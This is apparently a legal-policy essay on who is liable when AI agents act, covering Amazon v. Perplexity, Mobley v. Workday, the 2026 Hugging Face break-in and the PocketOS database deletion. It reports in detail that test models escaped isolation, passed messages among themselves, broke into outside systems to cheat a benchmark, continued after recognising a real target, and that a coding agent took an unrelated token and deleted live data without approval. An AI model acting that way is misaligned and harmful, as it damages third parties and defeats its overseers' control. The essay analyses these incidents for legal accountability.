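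Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* infers that developers of agents with greater autonomy could still be liable. But Smith wrote about the developer's control, which is different from the agent's autonomy. An agent that needs less direction from its user may be following its developer's instructions more closely, or it may not be following anyone's instructions.

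Lawyers at Ropes & Gray advise developers that product architecture now matters, and that keeping the user's device as the point of contact with other companies' systems lowers the risk. Developers can therefore plan around the ruling easily. A developer whose model sends clicks to a store through a customer's laptop would probably be safe, but might not be if the model sent the same clicks straight from a data center.

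Civil liberties groups welcomed the decision. The Knight Institute, which had filed a brief with the American Civil Liberties Union, called it a win for user control and for independent journalism and research. Researchers who study online platforms often use tools that depend on volunteers sharing access to their accounts, much as Comet does. Crocker (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation in *Appeals Court Agrees with EFF*, praised a "commonsense technical interpretation". McCarthy, who had called Chesney's decision "a shockingly poor effort", thought the Ninth Circuit had replaced a bad precedent with a better one.

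Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that website owners were best placed to guard against agents' "rogue actions and unintended consequences", and that the three judges should have deferred to Chesney's findings of fact, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (2026) reports that Amazon also feared the decision would "occupy the field" because there was so little other case law. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, supported Amazon. According to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026), the group complained of "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for its actions, and said the judges had disregarded evidence of Perplexity's control.

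The argument about deference is weak where it concerns the path the data took, because the companies largely agreed on that path. Whether it amounts to "access" is a question of law, on which appeals judges do not defer. The trade group's argument about control is stronger, because Smith did not explain how much control would be enough. Goldman warns of an "undefined and currently invisible line" beyond which the software provider becomes the one who acts. He recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, which supplied ticket brokers with buying software and, as he understands the facts, relayed their requests through its own network addresses.

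The Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case returns to Chesney's court, according to Everything-PR's *Amazon v. Perplexity Ninth Circuit Oral Arguments June 11 2026*. Smith decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far, so Amazon has not lost the suit and can look for proof that Perplexity's servers leave little for the user to do. If it finds any, the court will still have to decide whether the access was authorized and whether Amazon's costs count as a loss.

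Amazon could also try to add claims for breach of contract, interference with its property or unfair competition. LinkedIn made a contract claim against hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn's public pages. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ on the hacking statute in 2022, but later that year the trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ. Amazon may have a harder time because the contracts at issue are mostly with its customers. It would have to show that Perplexity had also accepted its terms or had encouraged customers to break them.

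### The company that screened the applicants

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs from 2017 on at companies that used Workday's recruitment software. He says they all rejected him, including one where he was already doing much the same job as a contractor. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m. He sued Workday rather than the employers, arguing that its software discriminated by race, age and disability.

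Workday replied that it was a software vendor, and that the federal statutes Mobley relied on restrict employers and employment agencies. In *Mobley v. Workday* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, July 2024), Judge Rita Lin agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because it did not find candidates for employers. But the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer. Appeals courts elsewhere had held that an outside company can be such an agent, and itself be liable, if an employer hands it a job that employers traditionally do. Lin held that rejecting applicants was such a job, and that Mobley had plausibly alleged employers had handed it to Workday. The rejection in the middle of the night suggested that no person had been involved.

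In Lin's reasoning, the legal agent is Workday, a company. She did not hold that software can be a legal agent, although she wrote that the statutes do not distinguish between delegating work to "an automated agent versus a live human one". Her decision is therefore consistent with both the Restatement and Smith's view that the Assistant is a tool.

A software vendor does not always become its customers' agent. Lin wrote that if an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and filter out everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. The same is true of the provider whose email program delivers the rejections. As Mobley described it, Workday's software did more than apply the employers' criteria by rote, because it recommended some candidates and rejected others.

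It will often be unclear whether the employer or the software's designer made a hiring decision. An employer that tells its software to reject anyone without a nursing license has made the decision itself, but one that asks for "the strongest 20" of 900 applicants has left most of the decision to whoever designed the scoring. Many employers will do something in between, such as choosing the criteria but accepting the vendor's default weights.

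Lin wrote that treating software decisions differently from human ones "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". She worried that companies could escape liability by saying that they had handed hiring to AI. As one example, she cited an older case in which an outside administrator was liable as the employer's agent for calculating pensions with tables that favored men. Under Workday's argument, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer software that did the same calculations. Lin also asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor whose tool secretly screened out graduates of historically Black colleges. The lawyer accepted that an employer unaware of this would not be liable for intentional discrimination, which would leave nobody liable unless the vendor was.

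Lin dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination because Mobley had alleged no facts showing that Workday intended its tools to discriminate. Knowing that the tools had an unequal effect would not be enough to show intent. The surviving claim is for disparate impact, which means that a practice falls more heavily on a protected group, whatever anyone intended. This is much easier for a plaintiff than a hacking case, which requires that somebody acted intentionally. Workday could not have answered the disparate impact claim by saying that its software learned by itself to reject older people.

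Employment lawyers quickly noted that the ruling could expose AI vendors to direct liability (See and Tyman, 2024, *Mobley v. Workday*). In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed people over 40 to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 she let claims under California's civil rights law go ahead, according to *Lin lets California FEHA claims proceed in Workday Lawsuit* (Morgan, 2026). Workday, which is based in California, had argued that the state's law did not apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that Lin called this argument "odd" because it would seem to subject the company to the laws of all 50 states and of other countries.

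The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of rejected applicants. On November 10, 2026, Workday opposed this and also asked Lin to break up the age group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday described itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argued that recruiters decide whom to reject and each employer chooses which features to switch on, so a court would have to decide job by job whether Workday had acted as an agent. It also said there was no evidence that its AI had scored most of the 15,000. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

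Workday's tools would be more like a spreadsheet if recruiters made every decision, but a recruiter who reads only the top-ranked applications has decided little about the rest. Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' declarations report the same results, rejection or no response, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people who join a suit about rejections will mostly have been rejected wherever they applied.

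### Whose tool?

The two judges were interpreting very different statutes. Smith resolved doubts in Perplexity's favor because the hacking statute is mainly criminal. Courts read the employment statutes broadly because they exist to protect workers, and their text expressly names agents. The employment statutes also allow an employer and its agent to be liable for the same rejection, whereas Smith wrote that "the user (not Perplexity)" had accessed Amazon. The word "whoever" in the hacking statute did not require him to choose between the two, since it can cover more than one person.

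The cases were also at different stages. Amazon needed evidence that it would probably win, while Mobley only had to describe facts that would make Workday liable if true. Lin's order doesn't bind any other judge, but Smith's opinion binds trial judges throughout the Ninth Circuit, including Lin, though only on what counts as access.

When a judge calls software a tool, who benefits depends on whose tool it is. Perplexity benefited because Smith saw the Assistant as the user's tool. Workday would like its software to be seen the same way, as the employers' tool. Lin instead treated it, in effect, as Workday's own means of doing a job Workday had taken on, which benefited the applicants.

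The facts explain part of the difference. Mobley typed his details into Workday's own platform, so Workday was more directly involved in the rejections than Perplexity was in accessing Amazon's servers. But under Lin's test, Comet hardly resembles a spreadsheet either, because Perplexity's servers help determine how to carry out the purchase.

### An agent that picks its own websites

Smith described a user who sends the Assistant to carry out "specific acts on Amazon.com". Neither he nor Lin had to consider an agent that chooses for itself which systems to enter. AI models made that choice in 2026 when they broke into other companies' systems during tests.

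Some of these cases are easy. If a user asks an agent for the cheapest running shoes and it tries four shops where she has accounts, she meant it to enter shops, and it matters little that she did not name them. If the agent reads only public pages, it probably doesn't matter who read them, because the Ninth Circuit held in the hiQ case that collecting public data is not access "without authorization".

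The case of the catering wholesaler's agent, which entered a freight company's pricing system, is harder. If the agent worked through the finance manager's browser, Smith's reasoning suggests that the manager or the firm entered the system, but the manager knew nothing about it, so the access was not intentional. If the agent ran on its developer's servers and connected directly, the developer looks more like the one who entered, but it didn't know about the access either. Calling the agent a tool rules it out as the offender but doesn't identify who committed the offense. The autonomy claim could then succeed even though the court had held that the software was only a tool.

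Lin would ask what the wholesaler had delegated and to whom. The wholesaler had let the developer's system decide how to save money, including which websites to use, which is a much broader task than sorting a spreadsheet. On her reasoning, the developer might count as the wholesaler's agent and could not put all the responsibility on its customer. But the hacking statute has no clause extending it to "any agent", and treating the developer as an agent would not prove that it intended the intrusion. Her approach works best where the law does not require a guilty mind.

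It could also help in a negligence suit, which Smith's opinion leaves open. A developer whose system selects the websites has arguably taken on a duty to make sure it selects them carefully.

A complaint would make it harder for the developer to deny knowledge, as with a chatbot's false statements. Amazon had warned Perplexity repeatedly, so Perplexity could hardly say it did not know the Assistant was accessing Amazon's site. A developer that ignored such a warning could still argue, as Perplexity did, that the customer's computer connected to the site.

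## AI models that broke into other companies' systems during tests

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI models they were testing had broken into other organizations' computers, which no employee of either company had asked them to do. The break-ins resemble the intrusion by the catering wholesaler's agent, except that OpenAI and Anthropic had told their models to hack something. Prosecutors would struggle to convict either company under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking statute, because the Act requires intent. The victims could more easily prove carelessness in a civil suit, though they might not recover much.

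### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. On July 16 it announced that an AI agent system had broken into part of its live infrastructure. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no evidence of tampering with the public models and data. The company did not know which AI model was responsible, and it reported the break-in to law enforcement.

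Five days later, OpenAI announced that the intruders were its own models. OpenAI (2026) said it had been measuring how well they could hack, using a benchmark in which a model must exploit a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. The models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers and broke in to get them.

Several decisions by OpenAI's staff had made this possible. They had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks, and had left off the filters that block dangerous hacking in OpenAI's public products because they wanted to measure the most the models could do. For safety, the staff relied on isolating the models, which had no direct internet access, only a connection to an internal service for installing software. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and got out through it.

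OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 26, 2026) showed that the company had received earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission. In early July, heavy agent activity caused an outage, and on July 5 OpenAI opened a security incident. The security team fixed the weaknesses it had found, and the hacking tests resumed. The leaders of that response did not know that agents had been passing messages to one another. By July 8 agents were back on the internet, and on July 11 they took control of some of Hugging Face's servers.

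OpenAI already had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it did not run it on these tests. OpenAI believes the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

### Anthropic's three cases

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, the earliest in April, Claude models gained access to the systems of three organizations. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three, and neither had noticed the access.

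The models were doing a standard exercise in which they had to find secret information hidden on another machine. Anthropic told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and it set no limits on where they could look. In fact, the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. Anthropic had also left off the safeguards it uses in its public products, though the models still had their safety training.

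The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 concluded that it had reached a real company and continued, gaining access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet but rejected the possibility. An internal research model stopped when it identified its target as real.

Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and wrote that the models "did what their evaluation asked". In saying so, it gave up most of the claim that the models acted on their own. OpenAI came closer to claiming this when it warned of "dangerous actions that no human directed", but it also wrote that the incident "should never have occurred".

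### What the hacking statute requires

*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, who told a Senate hearing that reports on the break-in would "read like a criminal indictment" if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". He is probably right about OpenAI, because in American law a company is generally guilty of a crime that an employee commits on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. If an employee had broken in, that employee's intention would have been enough to convict OpenAI. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but software is not an employee, and its reasoning does not count as the intention of any legal person.

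The comparison works less well for Anthropic. Suppose it had hired a human tester, told her that every machine she could reach was part of a simulation, and mistakenly left her connected to the internet. She would have broken into real companies' systems, but she would not have meant to enter any system without permission. She would have a legal problem only if she continued after realizing the systems were real, as Opus 4.7 did.

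The federal statute, section 1030 of the criminal code, contains several offenses that might apply. All of them require somebody to have intended something.

| Clause | What the defendant must have done | What must be intentional |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Entered a computer without authorization and obtained information | The entry |
| (a)(4) | Knowingly entered a computer without authorization to further a fraud | The fraud |
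| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly sent a program or command that damaged a computer | The damage |
| (a)(5)(B) | Entered a computer without authorization and recklessly damaged it | The entry |
| (a)(5)(C) | Entered a computer without authorization and caused damage and loss | The entry |

Clause (a)(2) fits the facts best, because the models obtained information from every organization they entered. There is also little doubt about whose tools they were. The court in Amazon v. Perplexity had to choose between a developer and a user, but OpenAI was both in its own test. However, no person intended the entry. Justice Department policy, which Johnson quotes, also requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have known until July 20 that its models were inside Hugging Face, and Anthropic learned of its cases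 weeks or months after they happened.

Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge", at least under the current statute. Utah's provision on crimes committed with generative AI would probably not help a prosecutor either, because it also seems to require that a person intended the offense.

### The recklessness theory

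Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, are more optimistic about a prosecution. They rely on the mention of recklessness in clause (a)(5)(B), and argue that a company may have recklessly disregarded a known risk if it deliberately turned off a very capable model's safeguards, told the model to exploit software and left it some connection to the outside.

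A jury might well call that reckless, but recklessness alone does not violate clause (a)(5)(B). The clause applies only to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result, and the three lawyers do not identify anyone who intended to enter Hugging Face.

OpenAI intended its models to break into the software prepared for the test. It had permission to attack that software, so this was not a guilty intention that the law could transfer to another victim. OpenAI is a little like a marksman who fires at a target on a shooting range and kills a passer-by behind a rotten fence. The marksman did not intentionally shoot anyone, but if the fence was obviously rotten, he may still be guilty of manslaughter, because homicide law covers reckless killing. The hacking statute, by contrast, does not cover recklessly entering a computer.

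The theory also requires damage, which the statute defines as harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems. Copying secret files may not count. Prosecutors would have a better argument for damage in the fact that Hugging Face had to rebuild several compromised machines.

Cohen and colleagues cite two cases in support. The first is *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, wrote a program that spread from one computer to another and released it in 1988 to show how poor their security was. The program copied itself much faster than he expected and crashed computers around the country. The appeals court upheld his conviction because he had intended to enter the computers. The prosecution did not need to prove that he intended to damage them.

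*Morris* rules out one version of the autonomy claim. Morris's program chose its targets and spread without further instructions, but this did not excuse him. However, he had designed it to enter other people's computers and chose to release it, whereas OpenAI's staff chose to confine their models. A closer modern equivalent would be a man who connects an agent to the internet and tells it to get into as many computers as it can. He would intend the break-ins even if he had no idea whose computers the agent would enter.

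In the second case, from 2021, a court in Georgia let a car owner sue Porsche over a remote software update that had allegedly damaged his car by accident. Porsche had meant to send the update to the car. Both cases hold that the damage can be unintended, which the wording of clause (a)(5)(B) already makes clear, but neither concerns an unintended entry.

### What the companies knew

Prosecutors can sometimes rely on willful blindness when they cannot prove that a defendant knew a fact. In a 2011 patent case, *Global-Tech v. SEB*, the Supreme Court took the doctrine from criminal law and defined it strictly. The defendant must have believed the fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it.

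OpenAI's account suggests that it had not yet extended its monitoring to the tests, which is different from willful blindness, such as switching off a monitor to avoid bad news. Willful blindness also normally substitutes for knowledge, not intention. Proving it might help show that OpenAI knew any entry would be unauthorized, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that OpenAI intended to enter.

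A company's knowledge is also hard to determine when it is spread among its staff. One team at OpenAI had seen an agent on the internet in May, while other people handled the incident in July. In 1987 a federal appeals court allowed a jury to combine what different employees of the Bank of New England knew about a customer's large cash withdrawals, which the bank had failed to report. Other courts have been reluctant to combine several innocent states of mind into a guilty one. Even if a court combined everything OpenAI's employees knew on July 8, it would find they knew that agents had escaped onto the internet before and might do so again, but that nobody had yet seen them break into another company from there.

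Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company could say it had not known that its models could break into other companies' systems. After the third or fourth incident, in his view, the next would be "at a minimum knowing".

That goes too far for most tests, because knowing that a model can break out is different from knowing that it will. Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. An engineer who starts one run under the same conditions can be nearly sure that it will not attack anyone, while a manager who approves 140,000 can be nearly sure that a few will. Criminal courts do not usually treat such statistical certainty as intention. For example, a construction company that builds enough towers can expect a worker to die eventually, but prosecutors do not charge it with intentional killing.

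Kajunju's argument is much stronger against a company that sees its model inside someone else's computer and lets the test continue, because a person then knows about the access and has chosen not to end it.

### Civil claims

Section 1030(g) of the hacking statute lets victims sue for damage or loss. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a victim could rely on "theories of recklessness or foreseeability". But victims can sue only over a violation of the statute, so Hugging Face would have to prove an intentional entry, as a prosecutor would, though on the balance of probabilities rather than beyond reasonable doubt. The subsection also rules out claims for the negligent design or manufacture of software, and a complaint about carelessly built models might resemble such a claim.

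An ordinary negligence claim would not require proof of intent. Hugging Face would argue that a reasonable company would not have let models with reduced safeguards attempt hacking tasks unless a person or an automated system was monitoring them. OpenAI's findings support this argument. In an evaluation it created after the incident, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls.

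OpenAI could reasonably reply that the filters would have defeated the purpose of the test, which was to find out what the models could do without them. But that does not explain the lack of monitoring, since watching a model does not make it worse at hacking. Anthropic would have similar trouble, because it has acknowledged that checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the logs during the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

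American courts generally do not let a plaintiff prove carelessness by pointing to precautions the defendant adopted after an accident, so OpenAI's new, stricter isolation would count for little at trial. Evidence that OpenAI already had monitoring software in July, and used it elsewhere, should be admissible.

OpenAI might also argue that the break-in was unforeseeable because nobody knew about the flaw its models used to escape, but this defense looks weak. Only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable, and a model told to break into computers could obviously break into the wrong ones. OpenAI isolated its models because it had thought of this danger. The fact that nobody knew about the flaw is better evidence that the isolation was reasonable, at least until agents began getting around it.

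Foreseeability also depends on the date. When Claude first entered a real company's systems in April, no AI company had publicly reported such an accident, and Anthropic could argue that its precautions were normal for the time. OpenAI could have made much the same argument in early May, but not after July 5. Since July 21, every company that runs hacking tests has had a public warning, in which OpenAI said it expected intrusions by AI agents "to become more commonplace". By October, Johnson called such intrusions "seemingly routine".

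The catering wholesaler has had the same warning, but it can distinguish its case more easily because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were trying to hack, with their usual safeguards off. A business that uses an ordinary office agent to cut costs, with all its safeguards on, could argue that these incidents were weak evidence of the risk of doing so. This argument will weaken if ordinary agents start breaking into systems too.

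Hugging Face's harder problem may be that it mostly lost money and staff time, because American courts often refuse negligence damages for purely financial losses between strangers. OpenAI could also try to share the blame with the supplier of the flawed software, and Anthropic with Irregular, as California's section 1714.46 would allow.

Product liability law fits the Hugging Face break-in poorly because strict liability traditionally applies to products that a company has put on the market, and the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, was running with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. The European Union's new product liability rules would not help either, because only individuals can claim under them and Hugging Face is a company.

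Hugging Face may not want to sue anyway. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said in OpenAI's announcement that he was grateful for the collaboration.

### Suits by people who were not hacked

On September 29 the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the break-in. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST says OpenAI violated California's computer crime statute, which covers anyone who "knowingly" and without permission accesses a computer system or causes someone or something to access it. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that LASST is seeking an injunction against further unauthorized access, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

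LASST cites section 1714.46 in its complaint to stop OpenAI from arguing that its agents did the hacking. The section may not help the group much, because it applies to AI that is "alleged to have caused a harm to the plaintiff", and the agents harmed Hugging Face, not LASST. The computer crime statute also gives the right to bring a civil claim to the computer's owner or lessee. OpenAI will probably challenge LASST's right to sue on both grounds.

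Even if the section applies, LASST has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control without proper safeguards. The internal team's observation in May partly supports this. But OpenAI can answer that its staff knew only about misbehavior on its own network, not about any entry into Hugging Face. Section 1714.46 should not prevent that answer, because it does not blame the AI.

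"Knowingly" should still be easier to prove than the federal statute's "intentionally". If OpenAI restarted the tests knowing that agents would almost certainly get out and enter other companies' computers, a court could find that it knowingly caused the access, even though it hoped they would not. The evidence published so far does not show that OpenAI knew this.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought a separate suit on November 16. He says that OpenAI's lack of safeguards led to the hack, according to *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (LAist, 2026). *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI". This reply objects to unfair treatment, perhaps in comparison with Anthropic, but does not blame the agents. An attorney general can enforce many of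 California's laws without being a victim, so Bonta should find it easier than LASST to show that he is entitled to sue.

### The executive order and the Federal Trade Commission

On June 2, a month before the Hugging Face break-in, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 4 directs the attorney general to "prioritize the enforcement" of the hacking statute against anyone who uses AI to "illegally access or damage" a computer. Cohen and colleagues conclude that companies testing agents with reduced safeguards may now face liability "that did not exist just a few months ago". The order may well make an investigation more likely, but a president cannot change what a statute requires, and "illegally" limits the instruction to conduct that already breaks the law. The order also mentions "employing AI agents" to obtain data unlawfully, which better describes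 a criminal using an agent as a tool than a laboratory that lost control of one.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, does not face the same difficulty, because a business practice can be unfair or deceptive under the FTC Act even if nobody intended harm. At a Reuters event on September 25, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, criticized companies for describing AI agents as if they were people to avoid liability. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," he said, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* contrasts these remarks with Ferguson's caution in 2024, when he opposed penalizing Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. The commission later canceled its order against the company.

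Ferguson's two positions are easier to reconcile than they seem, because Rytr's customers would have written any fake reviews, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic were running their own models. But his remark about tools leaves out the difficult case, in which the tool does something nobody told it to do. The remark describes Anthropic's tests better than OpenAI's, because Anthropic told its models to break in and get the secret, while OpenAI's models were cheating on their assigned task.

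Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan infers that companies will need detailed logs of who authorized each task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. Such logs could help either side. For example, OpenAI's records support its statement that no human directed the attack, but they also show that a team saw an agent on the internet six weeks earlier.

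The FTC confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (SecurityWeek, *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers*, 2026). Two weeks later it sent formal demands for documents, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards and marketing materials. The commission also plans to compel executives to answer questions (Bot Mutiny, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports*, 2026).

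To prove unfairness, the FTC would have to show substantial injury to consumers that they could not reasonably have avoided. The victims of the break-ins were mainly organizations, so this may be difficult. A deception case would depend on what the AI companies had told the public about their safeguards, which may be why the FTC asked for marketing materials.

### Proposals to change the law

The Senate hearing on September 30 focused on whether developers should pay for what their agents do. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired it, summed up his view as "if you break it, you pay for it", according to Liu. Hawley said Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declined an invitation to testify. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's call for new rules put him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

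Ohm told the senators that agents do not act independently of the companies that create them, but that hacking laws are badly equipped to deal with agents because those laws require a person to have intended the access. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that Congress may need to act because hacking law assumes that a human meant to break in.

Congress could make it a crime to enter a computer recklessly. That would cover a company that restarts a hacking test without fixing a known leak. It could also cover a student whose badly written program gets into a university's payroll system, or a security researcher who mistypes an address. A narrower offense might apply only to people who run software they know can break into computers by itself. Bailey doubts that amending the statute for AI would help, because such laws are supposed to be technology-neutral. Defining the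 offense by what the software can do, whether or not it is called AI, would partly meet his objection.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, announced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that companies would also have to report incidents and build the means to turn their models off. These duties would apply directly to the company, so nobody would have to prove what the company intended when a model escaped.

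House Democrats, who will have a majority from January, have signaled that they will investigate AI companies and seek new rules. Republicans complain that the government is not enforcing existing laws, according to Johnson (2026) in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*. That complaint seems partly justified for consumer protection law but less so for the hacking statute, because prosecutors could enforce it more vigorously and still find no one who intended to enter Hugging Face's systems.

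## A coding agent that deleted a company's database

On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that provides reservation and payment software to car rental firms. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. Four companies had a part in the deletion, and each can blame the other three. By contrast, it was fairly clear who was responsible when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other companies' systems, because each developer was testing its own models.

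PocketOS gave the task to Anysphere's coding tool Cursor, which was running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud host, stored the database. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day.

### Seven steps

The agent was working in PocketOS's staging environment, where programmers try out changes before customers see them, when it ran into a mismatched credential. According to Crane, it decided "entirely on its own initiative" to fix this by deleting a storage volume, a kind of virtual disk. It needed an access token for that and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also worked for deletions. The agent deleted the volume, which held the live data, with a single command to Railway that took nine seconds.

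On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway then recovered everything within half an hour of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacting Crane.

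| Step | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| A token that could delete live data was in a file the agent could read | PocketOS, by keeping it elsewhere or choosing a narrower one; Railway, by making the token's powers obvious |
| The agent chose deletion as the cure for a credential problem | Anthropic, by training the model to stop and ask; Anysphere, through the limits built into Cursor |
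| It searched unrelated files and used the token it found | Anysphere, by confining it to the files for its task; PocketOS, by running it on a machine without live credentials; Anthropic, by training |
| It sent the delete command without a person's approval | Anysphere, by blocking such commands until somebody approved; PocketOS, by insisting on approval |
| Railway's system obeyed at once | Railway, by delaying the deletion or asking for confirmation |
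| The backups seemed to vanish with the data | Railway, by keeping them separate and visible; PocketOS, by keeping its own copy elsewhere |
| For more than 30 hours, Railway could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data | Railway |

The AI played no part in the last step, which probably caused much of the harm.

Factual causation is easier to prove against Railway than it was for the wholesaler's customer with the broken freezer, because a delay before deletion would have saved the data no matter why the agent sent the command.

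Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power over a customer's account. Railway's Abdelwahab replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers could also create tokens for a single workspace or project, but admitted that the process did not make it obvious which to choose. This disagreement matters for dividing the fault, since a customer who picks the broadest token is more careless than one who has no choice.

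Both men described the agent as acting by itself. In a statement to ABC News, Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI". "Rogue" suggests that nobody was directing the agent, but "customer" places responsibility for it on PocketOS, which would help Railway more in court. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) found no statement from Anysphere or Anthropic in the days after the deletion.

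Crane relied heavily on what he called the agent's confession. When he asked why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed the rules it had broken. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that such text does not show real understanding and that AI agents can tell users what they want to hear. One rule the agent quoted was also about destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, and these do not include deleting a cloud volume. A court would learn more from the log of what the agent did. The confession is useful mainly as a sign that written instructions failed to stop the model, which supports an argument about Cursor's design.

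### Who was careless

None of the four companies could claim that such an accident was unprecedented. Nine months earlier, Fortune (2025) had reported that a Replit agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite instructions not to proceed without human approval.

Railway had a more specific warning. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a post on Railway's forum, reports that another customer deleted the wrong volume with the same command on April 13, eleven days before PocketOS lost its database. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour grace period for deletions on the company's dashboard did not apply to that command. Railway's best answer is that its documentation said so and that customers' automated scripts relied on the command working immediately. But a company that knows a slip can destroy live data, and already delays deletions made on its dashboard, needs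 a good reason not to delay those made with the command.

According to Crane, Anysphere advertised guardrails that could stop commands from destroying live systems. He also said that one of its staff had acknowledged a critical bug in December 2025, after an agent kept running commands despite being told to stop. If he is right, Anysphere knew that its safeguards could fail. The advertising also makes PocketOS's trust in Cursor look more reasonable.

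Anthropic would be the hardest of the three to sue for negligence. PocketOS would have to show that a reasonable developer would have trained the model differently, and that doing so would have prevented this deletion. Anthropic could reply that it supplies a general model and does not control which passwords a customer leaves on a computer. That reply would be weaker where Anthropic also makes the tool, as it does with Claude Code. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in September that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes.

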